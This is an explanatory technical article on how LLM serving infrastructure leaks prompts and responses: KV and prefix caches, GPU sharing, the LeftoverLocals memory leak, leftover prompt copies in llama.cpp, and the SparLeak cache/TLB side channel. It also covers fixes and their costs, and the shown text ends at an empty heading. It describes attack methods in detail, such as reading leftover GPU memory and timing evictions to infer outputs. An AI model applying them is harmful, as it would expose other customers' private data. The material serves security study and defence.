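# Leakage of language-model prompts and outputs through shared GPUs and key-value caches, and defences against it

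## How servers store and share attention state, and who can observe it

When a company offers a large language model as a service, graphics processing units (GPUs) process customers' prompts and generate the responses, and the serving software keeps a numerical record of that text in memory while it works. Because GPUs are expensive, operators share them. One running copy of the model handles many customers' requests, unrelated programs may run on the same chip, and the software often reuses the stored record of one customer's prompt when another customer's prompt begins the same way. Researchers have shown that each of these forms of sharing can expose prompts or responses to outsiders, and have proposed defences that slow the service by varying amounts.

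A few of the leaks expose data directly. Most work through a side channel, which is an unintended signal (such as a delay) that reveals something about data the observer cannot read. The observer is often a co-tenant, meaning another customer or process that shares hardware or a serving system with the victim.

### Attention and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers. These are stacks of similar layers that include a step called attention, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens when processing each token.

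Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out the calculation. Let $x_i$ be the vector that represents the token at position $i$ as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i$$

It then compares the query with the key of every token up to and including position $i$, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

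$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i1}v_1 + \dots + a_{ii}v_i$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. Real models do this in several parallel "heads" per layer, each with its own smaller vectors.

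The server stores each token's key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ in a key-value cache, or KV cache, because every later token compares its own query with $k_i$ and uses $v_i$. The stored keys and values never change, since they depend only on token $i$ and the tokens before it. The server doesn't keep the query $q_i$, which has no use after the model has processed position $i$. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a server without a cache would process the whole text again for each new token, about 1.1 million token computations in all. With the cache, it needs 2,499.

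The model generates text in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel on the GPU, fills the cache and produces the first output token. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, adding one key and one value per layer and head to the cache each time. Decoding spends much of its time fetching cached vectors from memory. Because prefill produces the first output token, the delay between sending a request and receiving that token, called the time to first token, depends heavily on how much prefill the server has to do.

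Cached vectors carry information about a token's position and context as well as the token itself. Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, a method called rotary position embedding. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes this rotation in the equations above as an extra matrix. Beyond the first layer, $x_i$ also contains information from earlier tokens, so the word "account" leaves different cache entries in two different sentences. If two prompts start with the same tokens and run through the same model, their entries are the same up to the first token that differs.

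The cache is large. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each head's vectors have 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A 2,000-token prompt takes about 262 MB. Llama is economical in this respect, because several query heads share each key-value head. For OPT-13B, an older model without that saving, Kwon and colleagues calculate 800 KB per token. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, Llama's weights occupy about 16 GB, and the rest has room for roughly 240 such prompts at best. A busy service fills that quickly.

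Early serving systems wasted much of the memory they set aside for the cache. They reserved one unbroken stretch for each request, long enough for the longest text it might reach, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the reserved memory held token data. Their solution, PagedAttention, borrows from how operating systems manage memory. It splits the cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of consecutive tokens, often 16, and puts them wherever memory is free. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 16-token block takes up 2 MiB across all layers. vLLM, the open-source server built on PagedAttention, reached two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency, and the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) called PagedAttention an industry norm. Blocks also made it easy for requests to share memory.

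### Matching a prompt against the cache

Many requests to a service start with the same text, such as a system prompt that tells the model how to behave, a set of worked examples, or the earlier turns of a conversation. A prefix cache keeps the blocks from earlier requests so that a new request with the same start can skip that part of prefill.

To find matching blocks quickly, vLLM gives each one a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from the block's contents. The hashes form a chain. In the notation of Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, with $B$ tokens to a block,

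$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens}_{0..B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{tokens}_{jB..(j+1)B-1})$$

Each block's hash covers its own tokens and the previous block's hash, so it depends on all earlier tokens too. Changing a word in the first block must change every later hash because it also changes the later keys and values. When a request arrives, the server hashes its blocks in order and looks each one up until one has no match in the cache. It then computes the keys and values for that block and all later ones.

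vLLM reuses cached attention state only in full blocks. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the project's documentation, gives an example with four-token blocks in which a second request shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one. The server reuses two blocks, or 8 tokens, and recomputes the third because only two of its four tokens match.

vLLM keeps a request's blocks in memory after the request finishes. It counts how many running requests use each block, and when the count falls to zero, it adds the block to a queue of free memory without erasing its hash or contents. The block stays available for reuse until the server needs the space, and the server takes the least recently used blocks first. vLLM also caches blocks that fill up during decoding, so the cache covers generated text as well as prompts.

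SGLang, another widely used open-source server, indexes its cache with a radix tree, in which each branch holds a run of tokens and points to their cached vectors (*SGLang*, 2023). Two conversations with the same system prompt share a path through the tree until their texts differ. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes the lookup as a walk down the tree to the longest matching prefix, after which the server prefills only the remaining tokens. The 2023 design stores the cache in units of a single token, so a request that shares 10 tokens with an earlier one reuses all 10, where vLLM in the example above reuses 8. This helps the operator, but it also gives anyone probing the cache a more precise signal. SGLang can also process waiting requests with the longest cached prefixes first, so a cached prefix may move a request up the queue as well as shorten its prefill.

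Both indexes work from token content, and Addagada points out that nothing ties an entry to the customer whose request created it. vLLM also hashes a few other things, such as the identity of an attached image or of a fine-tuned variant of the model, because these change the vectors. It also accepts an optional secret value, called a cache salt, that restricts which requests can match. Without a salt, sharing spans all tenants, and every request with the same prefix can read the same physical copy, as *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) explains. vLLM has enabled prefix caching by default since version 0.6.0.

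Sharing cached blocks between customers is sound engineering from the operator's side. The same tokens give the same vectors whoever sends them, so a customer who reuses another's block gets the same response as from a fresh computation, and no text passes between them. But reusing a block shortens the time to first token, and the customer can measure that.

### Sharing one GPU between programs

Customers of a single service share a prefix cache because their requests run inside one program. Separate programs can also share a GPU, for example when a cloud provider rents parts of one chip to different tenants. The main ways to share an NVIDIA GPU are time slicing, the Multi-Process Service (MPS) and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), and the components that programs share depend on the method.

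Two of those components recur in the attacks, the L2 cache and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The L2 cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps recently used data close to the processors. The TLB keeps recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. Both have limited room, so one program's data or translations can push out another's, which slows the other program's next access to the affected data.

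Under time slicing, the default, the GPU runs one program's work at a time and rotates among the programs that have work waiting. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports turns of about 2 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, with the chip switching early when a program runs out of work. Each program uses the whole chip during its turn, including the L2 cache and the TLBs, and the next program can find traces of that use. A program can also detect a neighbour with crude timing. In the same experiments, a tiny computation took 0.05 milliseconds on an idle GPU and a median of 0.27 milliseconds beside a busy neighbour. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for operators of container clusters, warns that time slicing lacks the memory and fault isolation that MIG gives tenants.

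MPS lets several programs compute on a GPU at once. Each program has its own address space, so it cannot directly read another's memory. An operator can cap how many of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (its processors) each program may use, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the cap does not reserve multiprocessors for a program, and different programs' work may run on the same one. The programs also share memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the L2 cache, and a fatal error in one brings down the others on that GPU. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that MPS is unsuitable for sharing between users because it lacks error isolation. An MPS server normally accepts programs from only one user, and NVIDIA tells administrators to lift that restriction only where they can safely disregard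 isolation between users.

MIG is the strongest of the three. It divides the chip in hardware into up to seven instances, and NVIDIA states that each has its own path through the memory system, with separate L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. But the partitioning is rigid. The smallest instance on a 96 GB H100 has about 11 GiB of usable memory, and Schieffer and colleagues used an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B to fit the model into it. An operator can also apply time slicing inside an instance, but the tenants within it then share an L2 cache again.

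MIG instances are not completely separated. NVIDIA's A100 has three levels of TLB, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* that MIG divides the first two but leaves the third shared across the whole GPU. When they simulated three memory-intensive programs in separate instances, competition for the third-level TLB reduced performance by 48 percent on average. They were studying speed, but interference that large is also a signal. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites work that used the same TLB as a covert channel, a hidden line of communication between two cooperating programs. Instances also compete for the chip's power budget and, as *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes, for the PCIe link to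 the host computer.

Operators usually provide MIG instances through containers, which are isolated environments on one operating system. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) observe in *PAGE404* that all the containers on a machine use the same GPU driver. They also found that instances on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module, share the hardware counters used to decide when to move data from host memory to the GPU.

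All of these mechanisms isolate programs, so they don't protect customers of the same language-model server from each other when a single program handles their requests. Even if an operator runs that server in its own MIG instance, all its customers could still share one prefix cache.

### Caches outside the GPU

A GPU with room for a couple of hundred long prompts soon has to discard cached blocks that someone may need again. Host memory and disks are slower but much larger, and loading a saved cache from them can take less time than repeating the prefill. *LLM Inference Serving* describes AttentionStore, which keeps caches in both and overlaps loading with computation to hide the delay. When contexts are long, a single conversation's cache can outgrow the memory left over on the GPU. Some operators run prefill and decoding on different machines, so they have to transfer the cache between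 them for every request.

Customers usually reach a service over an encrypted connection, but Luo and colleagues report that operators almost always process, send and store the cache in plaintext, because standard encryption of what can be gigabytes of data would add too much delay. They argue that the same applies to services that promise confidentiality by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the host cannot read. To reach high throughput, such services deliberately move the cache out of the protected area into ordinary memory or storage pools. Luo and colleagues regard this as a design decision that weakens privacy, and the attacker they consider can reach the data without exploiting a bug.

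### Three observers

An attack on this machinery starts from one of three positions.

The weakest observer is an ordinary customer who sends requests and measures delays. Addagada assumes that this customer can submit any text and time the first token to the millisecond, but cannot access the machine's memory or see how long other people's requests take. From a single delay per request, the customer must infer whether the server found a match and how far it extended, even though delays also vary with load. A vLLM-style cache reveals matches only in whole blocks, so the customer must supply every token of a block correctly before any signal appears. A radix tree can reveal a match token by token. With either design, a hit shows only that someone recently sent or received that text, not who. The customer's own test requests also enter the cache, so repeating a test may only detect the first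 attempt.

A party that can read stored cache blocks, such as the company that runs the storage pool or the cloud host of a confidential service, has far more information than a customer probing the cache from outside. Luo and colleagues assume that this observer has the complete keys and values and the model's weights, but not the temporary values in the GPU's registers. Assuming access to the weights is reasonable where the host owns the model or the service builds on an open one. The cache has one entry per token, in a known order, so anyone who knows the format can read off the length of the text. To recover the words, the observer must work out which tokens would have produced the stored vectors, but can test guesses one token at a time, while the probing customer has to guess whole blocks. This access matters mainly when the party holding the cache has not been trusted with the prompt,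 because a provider that already handles prompts in plaintext learns little new from its own cache.

The remaining observer runs a program on the same hardware as the victim. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the observer is an unprivileged process on an unpartitioned GPU. It can run its own computations and time its own memory accesses, but it cannot read the victim's memory or control when the victim runs. A slow access suggests that the victim has displaced something in the L2 cache or a TLB, and the observer infers from a pattern of slow accesses which regions of memory the victim used.

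Observing memory pages does not directly reveal text. Chen and colleagues note that GPUs manage memory in pages of 64 KB to 2 MB, while one token's vectors in one layer take up only a few kilobytes. For Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM's layout, which stores keys and values separately, even the smallest page holds one layer's keys for 32 tokens. The observer has to infer tokens from pages, and meaning from tokens, using statistical methods trained beforehand on its own prompts. This is easier when a server runs for a long time and keeps its cache in place. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that vLLM fixes the address of every block when it starts, so a mapping worked out once can stay valid from one request to the next. If the GPU fails to clear its internal memory between programs, the observer can read what the victim left there without relying on timing.

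## Reading data left behind in memory (LeftoverLocals)

In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, found that GPUs from several makers let one program read data that another had just left in the chip's working memory. Sorensen and a colleague, Heidy Khlaaf, used the flaw to read a chatbot's answers from a separate process on the same machine. Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw on 16 January 2024 under the name LeftoverLocals, after giving chip makers 125 days to respond.

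### Local memory and why it leaked

A GPU's large main memory, called global memory, holds the model's weights and the KV cache. Each of the chip's processors also has a small, fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. Programs explicitly copy data into local memory, usually numbers they are about to use many times, whereas hardware fills an ordinary cache automatically. LeftoverLocals exposed local memory, not the KV cache. Recovering text from a complete copy of the KV cache is a different attack.

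A GPU runs short programs called kernels, and a language model uses at least one for every layer. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) explain in *LeftoverLocals* that most platforms finish one kernel before starting another, even when the two belong to different users. The second kernel then gets the same physical local memory, which still holds the first kernel's data unless something has cleared it.

On a computer's main processor, the operating system prevents programs from reading data that others left behind in memory. As *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes, a process that reads main memory it has not yet written to finds only zeros, but GPUs manage their own memory and gave no such guarantee. Their designers came from graphics, where speed mattered most and leaks rarely had serious consequences. Programming standards treat a read of uninitialised local memory as undefined behaviour,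 so the result can be anything, and GPUs neither block nor log such reads.

*CUDA Leaks* reported the same problem in 2013 on two NVIDIA cards. A second process could recover everything the first had written to local memory, in the original order, as long as the first was still running. Global memory also leaked if the first process had ended and the second requested the same amount of space. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that this earlier work may explain why they found no leak on NVIDIA's newer hardware.

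The LeftoverLocals test used two programs. One filled local memory with a known number, and the other repeatedly copied out the memory's contents and looked for that number. The reading program needed fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no special privileges. It also worked when the two programs ran in separate containers.

### From leftover numbers to a response

Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked a language model with 7 billion parameters running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. They ran the model with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on personal computers. The card has 84 processors with 64 KB of local memory each, so one GPU call can leak about 5.5 MB. Across the model's roughly 33 layers, the total is about 181 MB per query.

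The observer first has to identify the model. Software for multiplying large matrices cuts them into tiles and copies the tiles into local memory, so each layer leaves behind about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of input. Over a full pass, the observer collects around 80 MB of weights. That is much too little to rebuild the model, but if the model has been published, the observer can recognise it and download the rest. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this matching would be straightforward and didn't measure it.

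The observer then waits for the final layer. Let $h$ be the vector that enters this layer, and let $w_t$ be the row of the layer's weights that belongs to token $t$ in the vocabulary. The model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The downloaded model supplies the weights $w_t$ for every token, so the observer needs only the layer's input, $h$. The layer's weights take up about 128 MB, too much for local memory, but $h$ is only about 4 KB. Because every token's score depends on $h$, an efficient kernel keeps all of it in local memory throughout the calculation. The observer copies $h$ and repeats the multiplication to get the next output token. If the victim's software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the observer gets those probabilities and a best guess at the token.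 Repeating this for each token reveals the response as the model writes it.

Finding $h$ in the leftover data was easy because, in this set-up, it appeared as 4 KB of decimal numbers with zeros on either side, a pattern that identified the final layer almost every time. The copied response still had errors. Some tokens appeared twice because the observer's program ran twice before the model had moved on, and others were missing because the program ran too late. A slightly damaged copy of $h$ could give a related word, such as "Facebook" where the model had named a different company. Sorensen and Khlaaf illustrate the accuracy with a sample conversation but give no error rate.

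They also replaced the victim's kernel for the final multiplication with their own, written in the more usual way, because the version of llama.cpp they used kept partial results in local memory instead of $h$. They say a more complex calculation would work on the original kernel, but they did not demonstrate it. The experiment also tested only a single user in a chat session, whereas a busy server handles many requests in one batch and so multiplies the final weights by many vectors at once.

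The flaw was probably a greater danger on shared workstations and university servers than in large clouds. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed it on Linux servers with several users, but thought big cloud providers were unlikely to put two customers on one unpartitioned GPU. They could not confirm this, because providers publish little about their set-ups. On phones, a malicious app generally could not use the GPU in the background while another app was in the foreground. Web pages using the GPU through the browser could read only zeros, because the browser initialises local memory first.

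### Affected chips and fixes

Trail of Bits tested devices from seven GPU makers and found the leak on devices from three of them. The table combines the test results with the makers' responses, as given in Trail of Bits' original announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), and in statements to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

| GPU maker | Test result | Response |
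|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two Radeon cards and one Ryzen processor | Optional isolation mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two Android phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Only zeros, but Google found the leak on other models | Driver fix in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros | Not affected |
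| Intel | Only zeros | No reply |
| Arm | Some non-zero data | Not affected: the data came from the same process |

The fixes don't reach every device. When Trail of Bits repeated its tests in January 2024, the iPad appeared to be patched, but the M2 MacBook Air still leaked. In its statement to CERT/CC, Apple mentioned only the newer M3 and A17 chips.

AMD's fix is off by default, so installing the new driver gives no protection until an administrator turns the fix on. *GPU Memory Leaks*, an AMD security bulletin last revised in July 2025, describes the fix as a mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears the GPU's registers between processes. AMD released Windows drivers with the mode in June 2025 for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the experiment. The bulletin gave a target of October 2025 for the older RX 5000 and 6000 series. Red Hat's bug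 tracker entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (Keshri, 2023), still had the status "new" in September 2025 and listed no fixed version.

Memory also has to be cleared before another program can read it. An open-source AMD driver already wiped local memory after each computation, but it used a separate kernel to do so. Sorensen and Khlaaf point out that an attacker's kernel could be queued between the computation and the wipe. AMD's mode prevents this by making programs take turns. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a cleaning program erases local memory and the general-purpose registers between jobs, and finishes before the GPU starts any new task.

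Registers, which hold the values a processor is working on, need clearing for the same reason. *Whispering Pixels* (2024) found leftover register data on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA, and used it to reconstruct a language model's output. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore leaked data from registers, although tests had found no leak from their local memory. AMD responded to the same research in *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* with its optional isolation mode. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* also cites an older flaw in Intel's integrated GPUs, which did not clear registers or shared memory when switching programs.

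### Prompt text in the server's own memory

A language-model server also leaves readable text in the host computer's memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, studied this in llama.cpp with four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They put a unique random identifier in each prompt. After the server answered, they copied its process memory and searched the copy for the identifier. A match showed which request the text came from.

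A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its prompt. The researchers then had 12 tenants use the same server process one after another and took one snapshot of its memory at the end. They recovered prompt text from 11 of the 12 tenants, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB.

They used a debugger to trace the copies to routine text handling. The server makes new copies when it decodes the request, inserts the prompt into the model's chat template and moves growing text to larger blocks of memory. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks the memory as free but doesn't erase the text. The operating system's guarantee of zeroed memory doesn't help, because the freed memory stays within the server process.

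The text stayed in host memory even when a GPU did some of the model's computation, because the main processor still prepared the prompt. With one of the models partly on an NVIDIA GPU, the researchers found nine copies of the identifiers in host memory after one request. All nine were still there after ten idle seconds, and after two more requests the researchers found 16. After the server shut down, they found none in the areas they could examine, but they did not check whether the physical memory had been overwritten. They tested only this model with a GPU and did not try running it entirely on the GPU.

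The study assumes that the observer runs a program, such as a browser extension or an editor plug-in, under the same user account as the server and can read the server's memory. A customer who only sends requests cannot do this. The result therefore matters most on personal computers and small shared machines, or after someone has broken into a server, when the intruder gets old prompts as well as current ones.

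Ibrahim and colleagues did find one way for an ordinary customer to access another's saved data. llama.cpp can store a conversation's processed state and reload it later if the operator turns this option on. The server checked that the customer had a valid key but not that the saved conversation belonged to them. One customer loaded another's conversation in all 200 attempts, and the model then repeated a secret from it in 126 of them. Because operators save this data deliberately, fixing the flaw requires an ownership check.

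### What clearing memory costs, and what it cannot stop

Erasing a small memory takes little time. *CUDA Leaks* found that clearing local memory added 0.27 milliseconds per kernel on one card and 1.66 on the other, regardless of how much of it the kernel had used. Clearing after each of a model's 33 layers would add about 9 milliseconds per token on the faster card, so it makes more sense to clear only when the GPU switches to a different process. For global memory, the time grows in proportion to the amount erased. AMD expects its isolation mode to slow programs mainly by making them take turns, and less by clearing memory. The slowdown depends on how many programs would otherwise have run at once, so it should be small on a GPU with one user.

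Finding every copy is harder. Developers can add clearing to their own kernels, but the relevant code is often deep inside libraries, and a compiler may delete the clearing step because nothing later reads the zeros. Ibrahim and colleagues had similar trouble in host memory. They changed llama.cpp to erase the KV cache and some of the buffers that held prompts, which reduced the 110 copies to 78 and the recovered text to about 3.4 MB, but they still recovered text from 11 of the 12 tenants. Erasing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6 percent.

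Clearing memory works against these leaks because the observer reads the victim's data directly, and overwriting that data with zeros removes it. Clearing doesn't stop timing attacks, such as those on the L2 cache, because they rely on delays in the observer's own memory accesses, and erasing the victim's data afterwards doesn't undo those delays. AMD's mode does prevent programs from competing for the chip at the same moment, but only because it makes them take turns.

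A prefix cache saves time only while its contents remain in memory. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, one model produced its first token in 35 milliseconds on average when the server had cached the opening text and in 980 milliseconds when it had not. Clearing discarded copies does not remove this timing difference, because it comes from data the server is still using. Erasing each customer's blocks after a request would remove the difference for later requests, but it would also remove the time saved by reusing the blocks.

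## Inferring prompts and responses from memory access on the same GPU (SparLeak)

SparLeak, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, works on models with sparse attention, which fetch only part of the KV cache for each token. The observer's program, the spy, detects which parts the model fetches and uses this information to infer what the customer asked and what the model answered. Clearing the GPU's memory between programs does not prevent the attack.

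### Sparse attention

With ordinary attention, a model reads the keys and values of every earlier token each time it produces a new one. These memory accesses depend on the length of the text but not on its content. Doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of query-key comparisons during prefill. Most of these comparisons contribute little to the output, because a small share of the tokens usually receives most of the attention weight.

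Sparse attention estimates which earlier tokens will matter and skips the others. If $S_i$ is the set of positions selected for token $i$, the attention output becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ now add up to one over the selected positions only.

Methods differ in how they choose $S_i$. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) built a small extra component, called an indexer, into its model V3.2. The indexer has several heads, each with its own short query $\tilde q_{ih}$ and weight $w_{ih}$, and it stores one short key $\tilde k_j$ per token. It scores every earlier token and keeps the 2,048 with the highest scores:

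$$I_{ij} = \sum_h w_{ih} \max(0,\ \tilde q_{ih} \cdot \tilde k_j), \qquad S_i = \text{positions of the 2,048 largest } I_{ij}$$

The model then fetches the full cache entries only for those positions. *LiteTopK* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, its successor V4 and the GLM-5 family among the widely deployed models that use this design.

Chen and colleagues tested three types of methods that add sparsity to a model with ordinary attention: methods that estimate a token's importance from the model's internal activations, methods that score whole blocks of tokens, and small trained predictors that pick the tokens directly. *SAC* (2026) observes that recent models have moved from adding sparsity after training to building it in.

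All these methods make memory access depend on the text. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two health queries differed only in the illness they named, obesity or asthma. LLaMA3-8B, set to select the top 10 percent of the prompt's tokens, accessed noticeably different parts of the same system prompt for the two queries. Output tokens also produced different access patterns, even when they were as similar as "health" and "healthy".

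### Watching the system prompt's pages

SparLeak targets a service that puts the same public system prompt before every customer's query. In the example above, the whole prompt came to about 2,000 tokens. Because the system prompt comes first, the model accesses its keys and values while processing the query and again while generating the answer. The spy monitors only the memory pages that hold these keys and values, and records which passages of the system prompt the model uses while processing the unknown query and answer.

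The spy, running on the same unpartitioned GPU as the language model, first has to tell prefill from decoding. Prefill produces a short burst of heavy computation, while decoding produces a long, nearly regular pattern that repeats once per token. Chen and colleagues located the switch from prefill to decoding with Nsight Systems, an NVIDIA profiling tool that needed no administrator rights on their machine, but they note that the spy's own measurements also show it.

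During prefill, the spy measures how often the victim's model uses each monitored page $p_i$. Before the attack, the spy finds a small set of its own memory addresses for each page. Data at these addresses tends to be evicted from the L2 cache when the model uses $p_i$. During the attack, the spy loads this data into the cache, lets the model run and checks how much of the data is still there. The more often the model reads the page, the more of the spy's data is evicted. Adding up these evictions over the whole of prefill gives a value $c_i$ for each page. The values show which pages the model used more than others, but not exact counts.

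Decoding requires a separate measurement for each token, which the spy makes using the TLB, a store of recent address translations. For each monitored page $p_i$, the spy finds a page $q_i$ in its own memory whose translation competes for the same place in the TLB. It loads $q_i$, waits for about the length of one decoding step and then times a second access. If the access is slow, the victim has probably displaced the translation by using $p_i$, and the spy records a 1 for that page and step. Otherwise it records a 0. A majority vote over neighbouring time windows removes some of the errors caused by imperfect timing.

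The test models took 50 to 70 milliseconds to produce each token. With time slices of about 2 milliseconds, the victim and the spy would alternate many times per token.

### From pages to words

Each page covers several tokens, so the page record doesn't show exactly which tokens the model selected. Chen and colleagues narrow this down using two regularities they found in sparse attention. In prefill, most accesses to a heavily used page are usually to a few tokens that the model selects repeatedly, while accesses to a lightly used page are spread more evenly across its tokens. In decoding, selected tokens cluster, so a page surrounded by other active pages usually contains several selected tokens, while an isolated active page usually contains only a few. SparLeak uses these regularities to produce a plausible token-level pattern that fits the page record, though not necessarily the true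 one.

SparLeak then uses a classifier to extract information about the text from the patterns. To infer attributes of a query, such as the illness it mentions, it rescales the prefill pattern to reduce the effect of query length, combines the patterns from all layers and attention heads, and predicts a label. To recover the response, it predicts the output token at each decoding step from that step's pattern and a summary of the patterns from earlier steps.

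The observer trains the classifiers in advance by running a copy of the model on known queries and recording which tokens it selects. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 queries per model to infer attributes, which took about an hour of computation, and 2,000 or 3,000 responses to recover tokens, which took 13 to 20 hours. They reserved a tenth of the samples for testing. An observer without the model's weights can send queries to the service and train on the page records that the spy collects. Training this way lowered success by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

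### Results

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on one NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. They tested three open-weight models (LongChat-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B) with each of the three types of sparse attention, using health, finance and legal queries. On average, the attack identified 90.9 percent of query attributes and 87.3 percent of output tokens.

The table gives some of the attribute results for LLaMA3-8B with block scoring. The ideal patterns come from the model itself, so they show how well an observer could do with perfect measurements. The random-guess column assumes that all options are equally common.

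| Attribute (options) | Random guess | Raw page records | Full attack | Ideal token patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 50.0% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Blood type (8) | 12.5% | 78.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Location (20) | 5.0% | 68.5% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Illness (60) | 1.7% | 66.5% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Financial entity (70) | 1.4% | 69.4% | 82.0% | 86.1% |

Across all the tests, the full attack was only about 2.5 percentage points below the ideal, so noise and coarse pages had little effect. Much of that success comes from estimating token-level patterns, although this step adds no new measurements. It probably helps because the main classifiers learned from token-level patterns, which raw page records don't resemble. Classifiers trained directly on page records did almost as well as the main ones.

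Success also varied with the type of sparse attention. Small trained predictors leaked the most, with an average success rate of about 95.5 percent for inferring attributes, while activation-based methods leaked the least, at about 86.4 percent. The lowest success rate was 55.2 percent, for blood type on LLaMA3-8B with an activation-based method. Better measurements would have helped little there, because even the ideal patterns gave 60.4 percent.

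The spy slowed prefill by 1 to 3 percent and decoding by 4 to 6 percent, and the worst slowdown stayed below 8 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that an operator could not distinguish these slowdowns from the normal variation of a busy service.

### Conditions behind the figures

The attack needs an unchanging system prompt and pages that stay in place, because the observer prepares a set of probe addresses for each page. Long-running servers often meet both conditions, since vLLM's block addresses stay fixed and a prompt that every request uses is unlikely to leave the prefix cache. The observer can train the classifiers elsewhere but must match probes to pages on the victim's GPU, and must repeat the matching if a server restart moves the prompt.

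SparLeak's method assigns each time window to one token of one response, which would also be harder on a busy server. Such a server decodes many customers' requests in one batch, and with a prefix cache those requests all read the same copy of the system prompt. The spy would then see the combined accesses of the whole batch.

Page size may be the most important condition. Chen and colleagues tested the estimation step with simulated pages of 5 to 20 tokens. At 20 tokens, success on the health data fell to about 57 percent without the estimation step and remained much higher with it. Real pages are larger, and even the smallest covers 32 tokens for LLaMA3-8B in vLLM. If the model selected 10 percent of tokens at random, the chance that such a page contained none of them would be $0.9^{32}$, or about 3 percent. Nearly every page would then be active at every step, so recording which pages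 were active would reveal little. The record is informative only because selected tokens cluster. A 2 MB page, the largest size, holds a layer's keys for 1,024 tokens, about half of the 2,000-token prompt.

The TLB may be even coarser. Li and colleagues describe last-level TLB entries on NVIDIA GPUs that each cover sixteen 64 KB pages within the same 1 MB of addresses. One megabyte can hold one layer's keys for 512 LLaMA3-8B tokens. If the L20 works the same way, the spy would struggle to tell neighbouring pages apart during decoding.

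The health queries were also artificial. Chen and colleagues took a table of patients' attributes and turned each row into a query, using templates that a language model had written. No query appeared in both the training and test sets, but queries from the same template could appear in both. Real customers also phrase things in more varied ways.

It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to models with built-in sparse attention. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens, so it would select all of a 2,000-token context, and its selection could leak information only in longer contexts. DeepSeek-V4 compresses its cache and then, in some layers, applies sparse selection to the compressed entries (DeepSeek, 2026). Its smaller version has 284 billion parameters, too many for a single L20.

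### A baseline for token recovery

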